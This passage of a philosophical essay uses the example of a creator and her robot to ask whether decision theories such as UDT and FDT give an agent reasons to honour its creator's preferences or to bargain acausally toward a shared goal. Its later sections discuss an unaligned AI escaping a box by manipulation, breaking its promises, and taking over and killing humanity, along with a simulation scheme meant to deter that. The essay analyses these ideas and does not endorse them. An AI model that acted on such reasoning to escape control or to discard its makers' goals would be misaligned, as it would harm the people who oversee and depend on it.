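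That is a strong objection to ignoring predictions that come from older code, but a much weaker one to using the creator's information. On Tuesday, Ada can build an updateless robot that takes every forecast of its behaviour into account, whatever code the forecaster looked at, and still give it a prior on which Monday's coin landed tails. That robot would refuse the blackmailer, as long as her prior left it open whether the virus would be released, and it would also refuse to pay for Monday's coin. Giving in to the blackmailer costs $100 million in the actual world, whereas refusing to pay for Monday's coin costs nothing there. A robot would lose out by refusing to pay only if the coin had landed heads, and Ada knows that it landed tails.

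### The creator's information and the creator's preferences

Suppose the robot does go back to before the toss. Let P be the probabilities Ada had then, *e* what she has learned since, and U(f, s) the utility of following policy *f* if the world is *s*. From Ada's standpoint on Tuesday, the best policy is the one with the highest

Σ P(s | e) × U(f, s)

and from the earlier standpoint it is the one with the highest

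Σ P(s) × U(f, s)

The robot can use the second formula without losing what Ada learned, because its policy can still specify what to do if the creator saw *e*. If Ada learned on Monday that the outbreak was in the hills, both formulas send the robot to the hills. They give different results only when what the robot would do after *e* affects worlds where *e* is false, as happens when somebody has predicted what the robot would do.

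The two formulas use different probabilities but the same U, which is Ada's. The $4,950 is a gain only for an agent that wants money. An agent that wanted the predictor to keep its money could consider the same coin flip from the same moment and refuse to pay, because a policy of paying costs the predictor $4,950 on average. Knowing less about a coin does not change an agent's preferences. The reconstructed argument therefore gives some reason to treat the creator's information as one more observation and discard it, but no reason to discard the creator's preferences.

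Boris is a partial exception, because he rigged the robot's prior to favour his harbour warehouse. A robot that reasoned from a standpoint earlier than that prior would escape his influence, but only because he had disguised a preference as information. Ada's wish to see people cured is in the utility function, which an earlier standpoint doesn't change.

The main objection to the argument is that an earlier standpoint still needs a prior and a utility function, which have to come from somewhere. The July 2009 post *Counterfactual Mugging v. Subjective Probability* concerns the source of the one-half probabilities in Nesov's sum. They come from the predictor's statement that the coin is fair, which the agent had to learn. A standpoint before that statement needs probabilities for different coins and different predictors.

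Those probabilities can reverse the answer. A commenter on Nesov's post imagined a second predictor, which gives $10,000 to anyone who would have refused the first. If *p* is the chance of meeting the second predictor instead of the first, a policy of paying is worth $4,950 × (1 − *p*) on average and a policy of refusing is worth $10,000 × *p*. Paying is better only if *p* is below about 0.33, and choosing from an earlier standpoint doesn't tell the agent what *p* is.

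Solomonoff's prior is one candidate for a prior that doesn't depend on any particular creator. It gives a possible world more weight the shorter the program that generates it, but the length of a program depends on the programming language. Researchers discussed this kind of difficulty in the comments on Dai (2023), *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever*, in which Dai looks back on his own theory. One commenter held that the prior is subjective, because agents with a given prior tend to do well in the worlds it makes likely, and no prior is best in every world. The commenter suggested that an AI could learn its user's prior, but added that it would need another prior to do so. Dai said he would find it unsatisfying if the choice of prior turned out to be arbitrary.

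There is no similar candidate for a utility function. The robot could try treating its goal as an observation too. It would imagine not yet knowing whether Ada will make it want cures or paperclips, and choose the policy that does best on average. Taking that average requires an exchange rate between cures and paperclips. Scoring each paperclip as 1 or as a thousandth represents the same preferences about paperclips, but it can change which policy does best, so whoever sets the rate has a large influence on what the robot does.

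Another LessWrong commenter describes updatelessness as a choice of whom to follow. An agent that forgets something becomes a different, more ignorant agent, so choosing what to forget means choosing which ignorant agent's policy to adopt. The ignorant agent's goal might even differ somewhat from the original agent's, as long as the original agent would still think it a good idea to follow its policy. This view comes closest to extending the argument from information to preferences, but the original agent must still use its own goals to decide whether to follow the policy.

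### Observation as a shift of attention

Nesov's January 2011 note, which Newsome recommended, also keeps the preferences fixed. According to Nesov's restatement in the February 2012 thread, an observation shifts the agent's attention but does not change its premises, its decision problem or what it could in principle know.

On this view, Ada's creation of the robot looks like one shift of attention among many. She saw tails and started thinking about the tails world, and the robot continues from there. That may be why Newsome thought the note was relevant, if he had something like the standpoint argument in mind. But the note gives no reason to replace the agent's original premises or preferences.

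It also explains why going back can be difficult. A robot that has stopped considering the heads case to save computing power may not notice that a counterpart's $10,000 depends on its answer. It may then refuse to pay, even though it never formally updated on the coin flip.

### How far back updatelessness should go

Dai wrote in 2023 that he was no longer sure UDT was on the right track. One problem he lists complicates the division between information and preferences. People seem to have indexical values, meaning they care about what happens to themselves in particular. Suppose a selfish agent is about to be copied, and each copy can then give up $1 so that the other gets $10. Before the copying, the agent wants both copies to do it, because it will be one of them, but afterwards each copy would rather keep its dollar. Moving the standpoint back therefore changes whom the agent cares about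 as well as what it knows. UDT avoids the problem by assuming that agents have no indexical values. That assumption fits a robot that wants people cured, but it may not fit the person who built the robot.

Dai also doubts that being updateless is always an advantage. Suppose nine in ten agents are updateless and cooperate in one-off prisoner's dilemmas with strangers, while the rest reason causally and defect, and nobody can tell which is which. With the payoffs from the copying case, an updateless agent averages 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 and a causal one averages 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 1 = 2.8, so the causal agent has no obvious reason to become updateless.

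Soto (2024), in *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems*, disputes the idea that superintelligent AIs will avoid various conflicts simply by being updateless. He points out that there are endlessly many agents between one that fixes its whole policy now and one that updates on everything, since an agent can update on some things and not others. An agent that lets its actions depend on what it learns can respond better to events, but others can exploit that dependence. The agent has to decide from its prior how much dependence to allow, and agents with different priors may commit to policies that clash.

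Yudkowsky replied that an updateless agent never needs to avoid information, because it reacts to whatever it learns in the way its past self would have wanted. Soto agreed, but said that the past self must then decide in advance which reactions to allow, and it may decide badly. That seems right, and it counts most against very early standpoints, because an earlier self knows less about the situations it is deciding for.

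In *Open-minded updatelessness*, Macé, Clifton and Kollin consider an agent whose prior leaves out a possibility. In their example, a game of chicken, Alice and a predictor drive towards each other. Alice loses 1 if only she swerves, 10 if they crash, and nothing if only the predictor swerves. A normal predictor swerves if it foresees that she never will, so she adopts a policy of never swerving. Then the predictor keeps coming, and she considers for the first time that it may be crazy and would never swerve whatever she did.

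If *p* is the probability she should have given to a crazy predictor at the start, never swerving loses 10*p* in expectation, while swerving when the predictor keeps coming loses 1. She should swerve if *p* is above one tenth. A closed-minded agent sticks to its policy regardless. An open-minded agent works out what its prior should have been and follows the policy that would have been best under that prior. But a normal predictor can foresee this and keep coming so that she considers that it might be crazy and swerves. Macé and colleagues show that no approach can always be best under the revised prior and also be safe from this kind of exploitation, and they prefer to give up the safety.

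An open-minded robot could thus correct Ada's prior when it thought of something she had missed, without having to look for a standpoint earlier than Ada's. Macé and colleagues leave open how an agent should set its revised prior and whether it should also be open-minded about its values.

*In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (Demski 2024) argues that an updateless agent can fail to learn. In its version of the mugging, the predictor returns every week and asks for another $100 because of the same coin toss. If the coin had landed heads, the predictor would have brought $10,000 every week. The calculation is the same each time, so an agent that follows UDT pays forever. After a hundred weeks, the agent has given up $10,000 for the sake of a world where the coin landed heads, though it has known all along that the coin landed tails.

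A broad prior makes this worse. Demski imagines an agent that initially thinks it is equally likely to end up on Earth or in a world of lizards, who reward anyone whose policy is to act on their own observations. If the lizards' reward is worth more than $4,950, the agent will refuse to pay Nesov's predictor on Earth, even when there are obviously no lizards there. One remedy he considers is a standpoint that trails behind the present, so that the agent eventually updates on each thing it learns. He doesn't insist that rationality requires this, but he thinks some compromise is necessary in practice.

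Demski asks what prior we should give an AI if we already had the correct human utility function. An imagined opponent answers that we should use exactly our own. But we don't fully know our own prior, so the AI would have to learn it from us, and the opponent concedes that the AI should update on what it learns. Demski thinks people are also still working out which prior they endorse, and he prefers to speak of the correct prior rather than ours. In the discussion of Demski's post, one of the researchers behind open-minded updatelessness noted that reflecting on how to set priors could lead to an "objective" prior, if there is such a thing. Such a prior would give no special weight to the creator's beliefs, though the utility function in Demski's example would still be human.

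Demski has since sketched a theory, which he says is unfinished, that makes how updateless an agent should be depend on what it cares about. An agent that cares only about the world it actually lives in may refuse to pay the $100, while one that cares about both outcomes of the coin flip may pay. If he is right, the robot needs preferences before it can choose a standpoint.

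## Whether an agent owes its creator for its existence

Once the robot has preferences, it may want to exist, and Ada could make use of that. Suppose she wants to earn back her savings, so she will build the robot only if she predicts that it will spend some time working in her pharmacy. A robot that wants to exist then seems to have a reason to work there, even if it has no interest in pharmacies and nobody could stop it from leaving. This is probably the strongest decision-theoretic argument for giving special weight to creators' preferences, because it doesn't depend on the robot being grateful or the creator having good goals.

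Suppose existing is worth 10 to the robot, working for Ada reduces that value by 4, and never existing is worth 0. Ada predicts correctly with probability *q*, whatever the robot's policy is. If its policy is to serve, the robot exists only when she predicts correctly, and it then gets 10 − 4 = 6. If its policy is to refuse, it exists only when she predicts wrongly, and it then gets 10.

Serving: q × 6 = 6q

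Refusing: (1 − q) × 10 = 10(1 − q)

Serving is better when 6*q* is more than 10 − 10*q*, that is, when *q* is above 0.625. If Ada is right nine times in ten, serving is worth 5.4 and refusing is worth 1.

The same calculation gives the most service Ada can demand. If existing is worth V to the robot, it does better to serve as long as the burden of serving is less than V(2 − 1/*q*). If V is 10, that limit is 4 when *q* is 0.625, about 8.9 when *q* is 0.9, and 10 when Ada never makes a mistake. The formula doesn't include what Ada spent on the robot. This is odd for a debt, since the robot would owe her just as much if the parts had been free.

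### An agent that knows it exists

The robot already exists by the time it can calculate these values. If it takes that into account, it refuses, because refusing is worth 10 and serving is worth 6, however good a forecaster Ada is. A causal decision theorist would refuse in any case. Once the robot has seen that Ada built it, an evidential decision theorist refuses too, because refusing can no longer be evidence that she didn't.

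Alexander Pruss (2025) defends this kind of answer for Newcomb's problem. He argues that if you know what the predictor did, you should take both boxes, though you should be sad to be the sort of person who does. He adds that the principles behind taking one box are unstable, because discovering that you are firmly committed to them makes it irrational to act on them. The same discovery about the principles behind taking both boxes does not. By this reasoning, a robot that found itself firmly committed to serving Ada would be irrational to act on that commitment, since it can no longer affect whether the robot is built.

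As with Monday's coin, an updateless robot's answer depends on which prior Ada gives it. If the prior includes everything she knows when she installs it, the robot starts out certain that it exists and refuses. She would foresee this and not build the robot, so to get her hours in the pharmacy she has to give it a prior from before she decided whether to build it. The argument from existence therefore depends on agents reasoning from such an early prior, and anyone who doubts that they should has a reason to doubt that they owe their creators for their existence.

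### Prometheus and Azathoth

LessWrong users were arguing about such cases a year before Newsome's remark. In *You're in Newcomb's Box*, a post from around the start of 2011, a trustworthy being offers you two boxes with $100 in each. You may take both or only Box B. The being then tells you that a god called Prometheus created you. He looked through blueprints for human embryos and created only the embryos he predicted would grow into people who take only Box B. His predictions were very accurate but not perfect.

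If being alive is worth a million dollars to you, a policy of taking one box is better as long as Prometheus is right more than 50.0025% of the time. Many readers still wanted both boxes. A commenter, Aris Katsaris, proposed a more extreme version to make the objection clearer, in which Prometheus creates only people who he thinks would choose to mutilate themselves horribly over receiving a million dollars. Katsaris would take the money because he already knew he wasn't a self-mutilator, even though there would be about ten thousand of them for every person like him if Prometheus were right 99.99% of the time.

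Another commenter thought it dangerous to update on your own existence, because no version of you can update on not existing. It's true that you can only ever get evidence that you exist, but that doesn't make the evidence false. Someone who treats their existence as certain isn't mistaken about the world, but their policy would have made them less likely to exist. The disagreement is over whether that matters now that they do.

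The second half of the post applies the argument to natural selection, which the forum nicknames Azathoth after a mindless god in H. P. Lovecraft's stories. People exist because their ancestors had traits that led to reproduction. If you should take one box to make it more likely that the million is there, perhaps you should also have as many descendants as possible to make it more likely that you exist, even when that means cheating or worse. The author hoped readers would refute this. A follow-up comment, evidently by the author, said that parents might have been a better example. Some parents must have been justifiably confident that a child would turn out a certain way and wouldn't have had the child otherwise, and some of their expectations must have been repugnant. It also said that the argument suggests "a truly marvelous hack" for building an AI that wants to do what its creators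 intended.

Suppose a couple had a son only because they expected him to run the family farm, and their forecasts are right nine times in ten. The argument implies that he should be willing to give up nearly nine-tenths of what his life is worth to him to keep the farm going. Few people would accept that, however good the parents were at forecasting. A defender of the argument can reply that our intuitions come from a world where parents forecast badly, so we shouldn't trust those intuitions about a couple who forecast well.

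The case of natural selection is easier to dismiss because natural selection has no foresight and doesn't model anybody's reasoning, so deciding against children doesn't make a person less likely to have existed. The author answered with a version of Newcomb's problem in which the predictor finds the past player most like you and fills the box if that player took only one. This predictor doesn't model your reasoning either, but you still seem to have a reason to take one box. A commenter replied that in the case of evolution your parents are that player, and you already know they had children. Even if 95% of people make the same choice as their parents, the 5% who don't have children exist too, because their parents reproduced. This reply relies on updating on your own existence, so it won't persuade someone who refuses to update.

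A better reply is that the ancestors were not making the same decision. Someone who has children because of an argument about Newcomb's problem is acting on considerations their ancestors never had, so the choice is almost no evidence of what the ancestors did. One commenter described a planet, very unlike Earth, where the choice would be good evidence. Conditions there stay nearly the same for a vast number of generations, and each generation dies without leaving messages, so everyone reasons from scratch to the same conclusion.

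Parents deciding to have a child can think about that child, but they know very little about how it will reason. Ada has the robot's source code and can run it. So if the argument works at all, it applies much more strongly to artificial agents than to human children.

### Schwarz's Procreation case

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares developed functional decision theory (FDT), a close relative of UDT. Like Dai's algorithm, FDT evaluates each possible output of an agent's decision function by the results it would have everywhere that function is used, including in a predictor's model of the agent. *Defending Functional Decision Theory* calls this link between agent and predictor "subjunctive dependence".

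In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Wolfgang Schwarz argues against functional decision theory (FDT) with a case he calls Procreation. A man is deciding whether to have children, and he knows that having them would make his life miserable. He also has reason to believe that his father faced exactly the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended having no children, there is a significant chance that he wouldn't exist, and he would much rather exist miserably than not at all. So FDT tells him to have children, which makes him miserable. A causal decision theorist with the same father would have no children and live happily.

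Heighn, who defends FDT in *The Omnizoid-Heighn FDT Debate #1*, calls the case unfair, because the father follows FDT whatever theory the son follows. In Heighn's version, Procreation*, the father follows the same theory as his son. To compare the two cases with invented numbers, suppose a happy life is worth 10, a miserable one 6 and no life 0, and that the father always does what his theory recommends.

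| | Son follows FDT | Son follows causal decision theory |
|---|---|---|
| Father follows FDT (Schwarz) | Has children: 6 | Has none: 10 |
| Father follows the son's theory (Heighn) | Has children: 6 | Never exists: 0 |

Heighn's complaint about fairness seems right, because in Schwarz's version the causal son benefits from his father's willingness to be miserable. But the case still shows that FDT can require someone to ruin their life for the sake of an event that is already over, and in Heighn's version it requires the same of the son who follows FDT.

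The commenter artifax raised a different objection under Schwarz's post in 2019. If the father had children only because the grandfather would otherwise not have had him, we can ask the same about the grandfather, and so on back. The first man in the line had no such father, so under FDT he would have stayed childless and the line would never have started. Artifax concluded that nobody who follows FDT can face the choice in Procreation. Schwarz answered that he never meant the father's choice to match the son's with certainty, so the case is possible. The line could also have begun with a man who wrongly believed that his father had faced the same choice, since the man in Procreation needs only some reason to believe this.

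Schwarz grants that selfish agents who follow FDT often do better on average across a population. He prefers to ask which theory gives better results across many decision problems, however the agent came to face them, though he admits he can't prove this is the right test. Heighn and another writer, omnizoid, have a similar disagreement about a predictor who creates people only if she expects them to cut off their own legs. Cutting them off is absurd, omnizoid argues, because decision theories are not about what kind of agent to be. Heighn replies in *The Omnizoid-Heighn FDT Debate #3* that decision theories are about this, and that the decision happens twice, first in the predictor's head before she creates anyone. In *Contra Heighn Contra Me Contra Functional Decision Theory*, omnizoid attributes nearly all of Heighn's replies to a single error.

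Ada has good reason to care which agents do best on average, because she is choosing what to build. It is less obvious that an agent who already exists, and could lose its legs, should care too. Schwarz adds that an engineer who wants agents to cooperate can keep causal decision theory and change what the agents care about. Ada could make the robot enjoy pharmacy work, so that it would turn up every morning without owing her anything.

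### Predictions that depend on the agent

So far *q* has stood for how often Ada is right, but a creator can be right very often without giving the robot any reason to serve. Suppose 95 of every 100 robots from her workshop are willing to work in the pharmacy. If she predicts that every robot will work there and builds them all, she is right 95% of the time. A robot with a policy of refusing would still exist, and would have 10 instead of 6.

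Whether the robot should serve depends on how much its policy changes its chance of existing. Let *s* be the probability that Ada builds it if it would serve, and *r* the probability that she builds it if it would refuse. Serving is better only when 6*s* is more than 10*r*, that is, when *r* is less than 0.6*s*. If she builds the robot either way, both probabilities are 1 and it should refuse.

Soares applied this point to superintelligent AI in a 2022 essay, *Decision theory does not imply that we get to have nice things*. Some people hoped that an AI with no concern for humans might still leave humans a share of the universe, because agents that follow theories like FDT cooperate with one another. Soares replied that such agents cooperate only when cooperating gets them more of what they want. For example, they take both boxes if the predictor would have filled both whatever they chose.

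Suppose an AI that wants only paperclips is locked in a box, and a human is deciding whether to let it out in return for half the universe. The human can't read the AI's mind in detail and guesses that there is a 50% chance it will keep the bargain. Letting it out is then worth a quarter of the universe on average, so the human opens the box. But the human would also have opened it for an AI that looked the same and planned to break the bargain, so the AI would give up half the universe by keeping its word and gain nothing in return. Soares thought it more likely that the AI would manipulate its way out, or that people would release it without any bargain. He also thought that anyone who understood an AI well enough to make its release depend on what it would later do could probably build one that wanted to help them in the first place.

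*AIs Won't Keep Their Promises*, from If Anyone Builds It, gives two further reasons for pessimism. A superintelligence is unlikely to have a human sense of honour, and nobody could punish it for breaking its word. The lack of punishment is no objection to the argument from existence, because that argument never relied on punishment. The lack of honour matters more, because honour makes people keep promises even to those who couldn't have predicted whether they would.

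### Agents that might be inside a test

Ada might make her prediction by running a complete copy of the robot and watching what it does. A robot that is asked to serve then can't be sure whether it is the finished robot or the copy. Commenters on *You're in Newcomb's Box* made the same suggestion about Prometheus, who might need to simulate people to find out what they would choose. Schwarz's critics similarly argued that a blackmail victim might be only a hypothetical person in the blackmailer's reasoning. Schwarz replied that he was sure he was real, and that nothing he did could make him merely hypothetical. That reply answers the worry about hypothetical people, but the robot can't use it to rule out being the copy, because a running copy is as real as any other program.

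Let *t* be the robot's probability that it is the test copy, and suppose it cares about the finished robot as it would about itself. If it serves, it gets 6 either way, as long as the finished robot also serves. If it refuses, it gets nothing when it is the test copy and 10 when it is the finished one, or 10(1 − t) on average, so it should serve if *t* is above 0.4. In this case even a robot that updates on its own existence has a reason to serve, because its choice may still cause Ada to build the finished version.

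Matolcsi (2024), in *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, bases a reply to Soares on this kind of uncertainty. Suppose that humanity, somewhere, builds a superintelligence that shares its goals and comes to control a large part of the universe. The superintelligence could then run many simulations of societies about to build powerful AI, realistic enough to fool an AI that has only just taken over. If a simulated AI leaves the humans alive and permanently binds itself not to harm them, the simulators give it ten planets in the real universe. If it harms them, or first tries to find out whether it is in a simulation, the best it can expect is a server to run on.

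An AI that has taken over the real Earth can't tell that it isn't in one of these simulations. By sparing humanity, it loses one planet if its world is real and gains ten if its world is simulated. If it cares only about how many planets it gets, and *p* is its probability of being in such a simulation, it should spare humanity when 10*p* is more than 1 − *p*, which is when *p* is above 1/11. It also has to commit itself early, because once it is clever enough to work out that its world is real, it has nothing to gain by sparing humanity. Matolcsi therefore makes an early commitment part of what the simulators reward.

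According to Matolcsi, Soares conceded in the comments on his own essay that something like this might work, but raised three doubts. The outcome might already be almost settled. If humanity were 75 lucky coin tosses away from success, its chance would be about 1 in 4 × 10²², and the few successful civilisations would hardly have enough to trade for a single star on behalf of the failed ones. They also wouldn't know whether the AI that had killed their counterparts wanted paperclips or gold obelisks. And they might prefer to spend their planets on themselves.

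Matolcsi answers that the chance is surely not so small, and that it should be measured by how often civilisations roughly like ours succeed, not by how likely ours is to succeed from here. The simulators don't have to guess the AI's goals, because they can watch it and then hand over planets for it to use as it likes, within moral limits. And some people would give up resources to save others from being killed, as Matolcsi intends to, even if a strict total utilitarian wouldn't.

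He doesn't claim that the plan is safe. An AI might ignore the idea of simulations, or kill billions of people while taking over. Sparing Earth might also slow its expansion into space, which could make it lose far more than one planet, though he thinks the simulators could make up for the loss. The possibility most relevant to creators is that there may be many kinds of simulators who want different things. If most of them rewarded AIs for building obelisks, the same calculation would favour obelisks. An AI built by humans has some evidence that the descendants of humans are running its world, but it would spare its makers because the simulators might reward it, and it would do the same for strangers if the simulators preferred them.

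### What the creator is paid for

Ada's actual robot cares about cures and places no value on its own existence. A commenter on *You're in Newcomb's Box* made this point about an impartial AI, which wouldn't mind never having existed if somebody else would have been alive and happy instead. Suppose the robot cures 10 people a day, or 6 if it also works in the pharmacy. If Ada would leave the town without a robot whenever she predicted a refusal, the original calculation still applies, with cures in place of existence. But if she would build a more willing robot instead, a policy of serving leads to 6 cures a day whatever she predicts. A policy of refusing leads to 10(1 − q) + 6q = 10 − 4q, which is more than 6 unless her predictions are perfect, so this robot should refuse.

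She could instead program the robot to value existing and then collect what it owes her, which is the "hack" from the LessWrong discussion. But if she can program it to value existing, she can presumably program it to do the pharmacy work directly, so the debt would be a roundabout way of using influence she already had.

Now suppose that Ada would build the robot whatever it was going to do, but Boris controls the workshop's electricity and switches on only those robots that he predicts will buy his crates. The robot's chance of ever running depends on how it would treat Boris and not on how it would treat Ada, so the argument gives it a reason to buy crates but no reason to work in the pharmacy. The robot has this reason because Boris predicts its behavior well and acts on his prediction, even though he did not design it. The argument gives a robot the same kind of reason to benefit its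 creator only if the creator also predicts its behavior well and decides on that basis whether it will run.

Ada wants people cured, and a robot that refuses to work in her pharmacy still cures people, so she would probably build it even if she foresaw the refusal. In that case it owes her nothing. It would owe her something only if she were willing to leave the sick without a robot rather than lose her wages. Yet people usually feel they owe more to someone who would have helped them regardless.

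## Whether wise agents would bargain their way to a common goal

Boris could influence the robot because he controlled something it needed. Any agent that can cure people or keep them sick could influence it in a similar way, and there may be very many such agents. If the robot made deals with all of them, Ada's wishes could become only a small part of what it works for, even though nobody had told it to disregard her.

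In the February 2012 thread, Paul Christiano read Newsome as saying that sufficiently wise agents might, through implicit bargaining, all pursue one mixture of their values, which he called an "overgoal". Even a selfish agent would join in, because the others would serve its interests in return. On this reading, the robot still pursues Ada's goals, but as part of the mixture, alongside everyone else's.

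Christiano thought it plausible, but not very likely, that wise agents would bargain their way to a common goal. He saw this as the most extreme of several views about how much altruism a wise agent could justify from self-interest alone. Weaker views seemed well supported to him, such as the view that wise agents would cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma.

### The coordination game

Another commenter, who rejected Newsome's conclusions, set out the game that the idea requires. The agents are too far apart to affect one another physically. Each cares about some things that the others can influence, and each knows the others' values and decision procedures. They bargain acausally, which means that, without communicating, each works out the most efficient bargains they could have made and acts as if they had made them, provided it predicts that the others will do the same.

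Suppose Ada's robot has 100 units of material, each of which can make one cure or three paperclips. An agent in a distant galaxy wants only paperclips and has 100 units of a different material, each of which can make one paperclip or three cures. The robot values cures wherever they happen, and the distant agent values paperclips in the same way.

| | Distant agent makes paperclips | Distant agent makes cures |
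|---|---|---|
| Robot makes cures | 100 cures, 100 paperclips | 400 cures, 0 paperclips |
| Robot makes paperclips | 0 cures, 400 paperclips | 300 cures, 300 paperclips |

Each gets 100 of what it wants if both work for themselves, and 300 if they swap. But this is a prisoner's dilemma. Whatever the distant agent does, the robot brings about 100 more cures by making them itself, so a causal decision theorist would never swap. An agent that follows UDT would swap if its partner would foresee a refusal and refuse as well.

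Ada's robot would then make nothing but paperclips. That is a good bargain by Ada's standards if she cares as much about sick people in other galaxies as about her neighbours. If she cares only about her neighbours and gives the robot the same goal, the distant agent has nothing to offer it, so the robot keeps working in the town.

The mixture that the two agents pursue can be written as

w × cures + (1 − w) × paperclips

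where *w* is the weight on Ada's goal. The robot makes paperclips as long as 3(1 − w) is more than *w*, and the distant agent makes cures as long as 3*w* is more than 1 − *w*. Any *w* between a quarter and three quarters therefore leads to the same swap. Ada's goal could count three times as much as the other one, or a third as much, and she would get 300 cures either way.

### When there is nothing to trade

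Suppose instead that the distant agent wants people to stay sick, and that every cure is exactly as bad for it as it is good for the robot. Then no deal can help both. A commenter raised this objection in 2012, calling it crazy to expect an arbitrary set of intelligent agents to cooperate on a single overgoal. The commenter who had set out the game replied that it was only about agents who benefit from cooperating, and that agents with nothing to gain would act as they would have anyway. A further question was whether Newsome's objective morality meant only that wise agents sometimes cooperate when this serves their ends. The answer was no, because Newsome started from thoughts like these and went much further. The objection shows that wise agents need not all share a goal, though those with something to trade still might.

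Total opposition may be rare, because opponents usually care about other things too. *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* (Oesterheld, 2017) quotes an example from the philosopher Toby Ord. Charities for and against gun control spend money cancelling each other out, and both sides could do better by giving some of it to a cause they agree on.

An agent with no resources gets nothing from a bargain, however wise it is. If the distant agent has no material, it can't produce any cures, so the robot makes 100 cures and no paperclips. The sick people in Ada's town also have nothing the robot needs. The robot cures them because it wants people cured. If it wanted something else, bargaining would help them only if some other agent with resources cared about them.

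The most important case for a creatorless theory is one where the robot drops Ada's goal before the bargaining starts. It might decide that coming from a creator doesn't in itself earn a goal any weight, and offer to work for whatever the others want. The distant agent then has no reason to make cures. The robot makes 300 paperclips, the distant agent makes 100, and nobody is cured. A mixture contains cures only if some party to the bargain wants them, so Christiano's idea can't justify discarding a creator's goal before the bargaining starts.

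### How an agent's values enter the mixture

Nesov asked how an agent could bring its values to such a bargain. He argued that an agent is the way it decides, so its values should show in its decisions. But if every agent acts for the mixture, each one's decisions reflect the mixture instead of its own values. For example, someone watching the robot make paperclips for another galaxy would not guess that it wanted cures.

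Christiano answered that an agent's values presumably enter through what it would have done if its actions had no connection with those of the others. Without the distant agent, the robot would have made 100 cures. That is its disagreement point, or what it gets if the parties strike no bargain, and it has no reason to accept a deal that gives it less. Christiano admitted that this picture was "confused at best", though he thought it was coherent.

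The commenter who had set out the game gave a simpler answer. Many different sets of values lead to the same action, so anyone who looks only at the action loses information. The agents in the game know one another's values directly, and each uses them to work out what to expect from the others. This works like any other negotiation, except that it is indirect.

Nesov still doubted that hypothetical actions were the right place to look for an agent's values. He thought those values involve more than the agent as it first appears, because its later decisions reveal something new even if they follow strictly from how somebody built it. This may be true, but a distant agent that has to predict the robot can't wait for those decisions. It has to start from the robot's construction, which Ada determined. Her goals therefore affect the bargain through the robot's disagreement point, even if the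 robot never thinks of them as hers.

### Reaching the same deal without contact

Real agents are unlikely to know one another's values and decision procedures completely. Even if they did, the robot would have to predict an agent that is also predicting the robot, and if each tried to do this by simulating the other, the simulations would never end.

Critch (2023), in *Acausal normalcy*, argues that agents can avoid this by writing proofs about each other, which also takes much less computing power. He relies on a result called Payor's Lemma. Let *x* be the statement that both agents swap, and □*x* the statement that *x* is provable. Suppose the agents' designs guarantee that

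□(□x → x) → x

In words, they will both swap if it is provable that a proof of their swapping would be enough to make them swap. Any proof of *x* can be turned into a proof of the weaker statement □x → x, and by design that makes *x* true, so a proof of *x* would be enough. This reasoning is itself the proof that the agents' designs require, so they swap. The lemma shows that mutual prediction doesn't have to go on forever, but not that distant agents will have designs of this kind, or that either of them could find out.

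Another approach depends on the agents being similar. Oesterheld describes a game, based on one by the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, in which 20 people who think alike each choose between giving $2 to every other player and taking $5 for themselves. Each ends up with $38 if all give, but only $5 if all take. A single taker among givers would get $43, but a player who thinks like the others can't expect to be the only taker. Hofstadter called cooperation on these grounds "superrationality".

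The similarity needn't be perfect. Suppose the distant agent makes the same choice as the robot with probability *p*. Under evidential decision theory, the robot expects 300*p* cures from swapping and 100 + 300(1 − *p*) from refusing, so it should swap if *p* is above two thirds. If *p* is 80%, the expected numbers are 240 and 160.

In an experiment Hofstadter reported in 1983, 14 of 20 friends he had chosen for their rationality defected, and most of those who cooperated gave reasons other than superrationality. One player assumed that everyone would think as he did, estimated that a third of them would cooperate, and calculated that he would earn more by defecting. This isn't strong evidence about much wiser agents. But Oesterheld grants that superrationality can't be tested, because a causal decision theorist can always say that a cooperator's partner would have cooperated anyway.

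Oesterheld considers Gary Drescher's book *Good and Real* (2006) the most thorough earlier treatment. Drescher calls the principle "subjunctive reciprocity" and uses it to defend a wide range of altruistic behaviour. He also points out that the agents being helped don't need to be able to return the help. Oesterheld illustrates this with a long line of players who reason alike and don't know their places in it. Each can take $2 or give the next player $5. If a player gives, the previous player probably gave too, so the giver gets $5 instead of $2, even though the next player can never return the money.

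Creators and the agents they build can form a line like this, since Ada can do a lot for the robot when she builds it, and the robot can do a lot for any successors it builds. The argument gives each of them a reason to treat its creations well, but no particular reason to help its creator in return. If Ada is still around and needs help, the robot may have a reason to help her, because agents who reason like it would do the same for others. But it would have the same reason to help anyone else in her position, regardless of who built the robot. Oesterheld suggests that agents gain more by helping those who reason more like them. If so, Ada would get a larger share of the robot's help if she had copied her way of thinking into it, but so would any stranger who thought the same way.

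This kind of cooperation is fragile. If the players know their places in line, the first has no predecessor and takes the $2. The second can predict this and does the same, and so does everyone after them. Updateless players avoid the problem because they choose as if they didn't know their places.

### How much weight the creator's goal gets

Drescher was mainly concerned with people on Earth, where Oesterheld thinks the effect is weak because people have better evidence about one another than their own choices provide. Oesterheld applies the idea to a universe large enough to contain a huge number of agents who will never meet. He argues that all those who reason in this way should maximise the same compromise, a weighted sum of all their utility functions. The economist John Harsanyi proved that a compromise must be a weighted sum if it ranks one prospect at least as high as another whenever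 every party does. The robot could meet this condition by putting all the weight on cures, so the case for sharing needs a further argument.

Oesterheld argues that a bias towards one's own goal wastes opportunities. In a variant of the example, each unit makes either 1 of an agent's own good or 1.5 of the other's. If both agents count their own goal double, neither swaps, and each gets 100. With impartial weights, each would get 150. Since agents who reason alike will adopt the same bias, the robot does better by having none. Two robots in the same situation, one built by Ada and one by a paperclip enthusiast, would then do the same thing. This comes closer than anything in the 2012 thread to a worked-out theory that gives the creator's preferences no special weight.

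However, impartial weights needn't be equal. Oesterheld's example is a millionaire and a beggar with different preferences. If their compromise gives both sets of preferences equal weight, the millionaire spends half her money on the beggar's wishes and gets little back, so she has no reason to agree. Likewise, the robot has no reason to accept equal weights if it has 100 units of material and the distant agent has only 10, with the original rates of exchange.

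| Rule | Cures | Paperclips |
|---|---|---|
| No bargain | 100 | 10 |
| Largest total of cures and paperclips | 30 | 300 |
| Equal gains, counting one cure as one paperclip | 120 | 30 |
| Largest product of the two gains | 113 | 50 |

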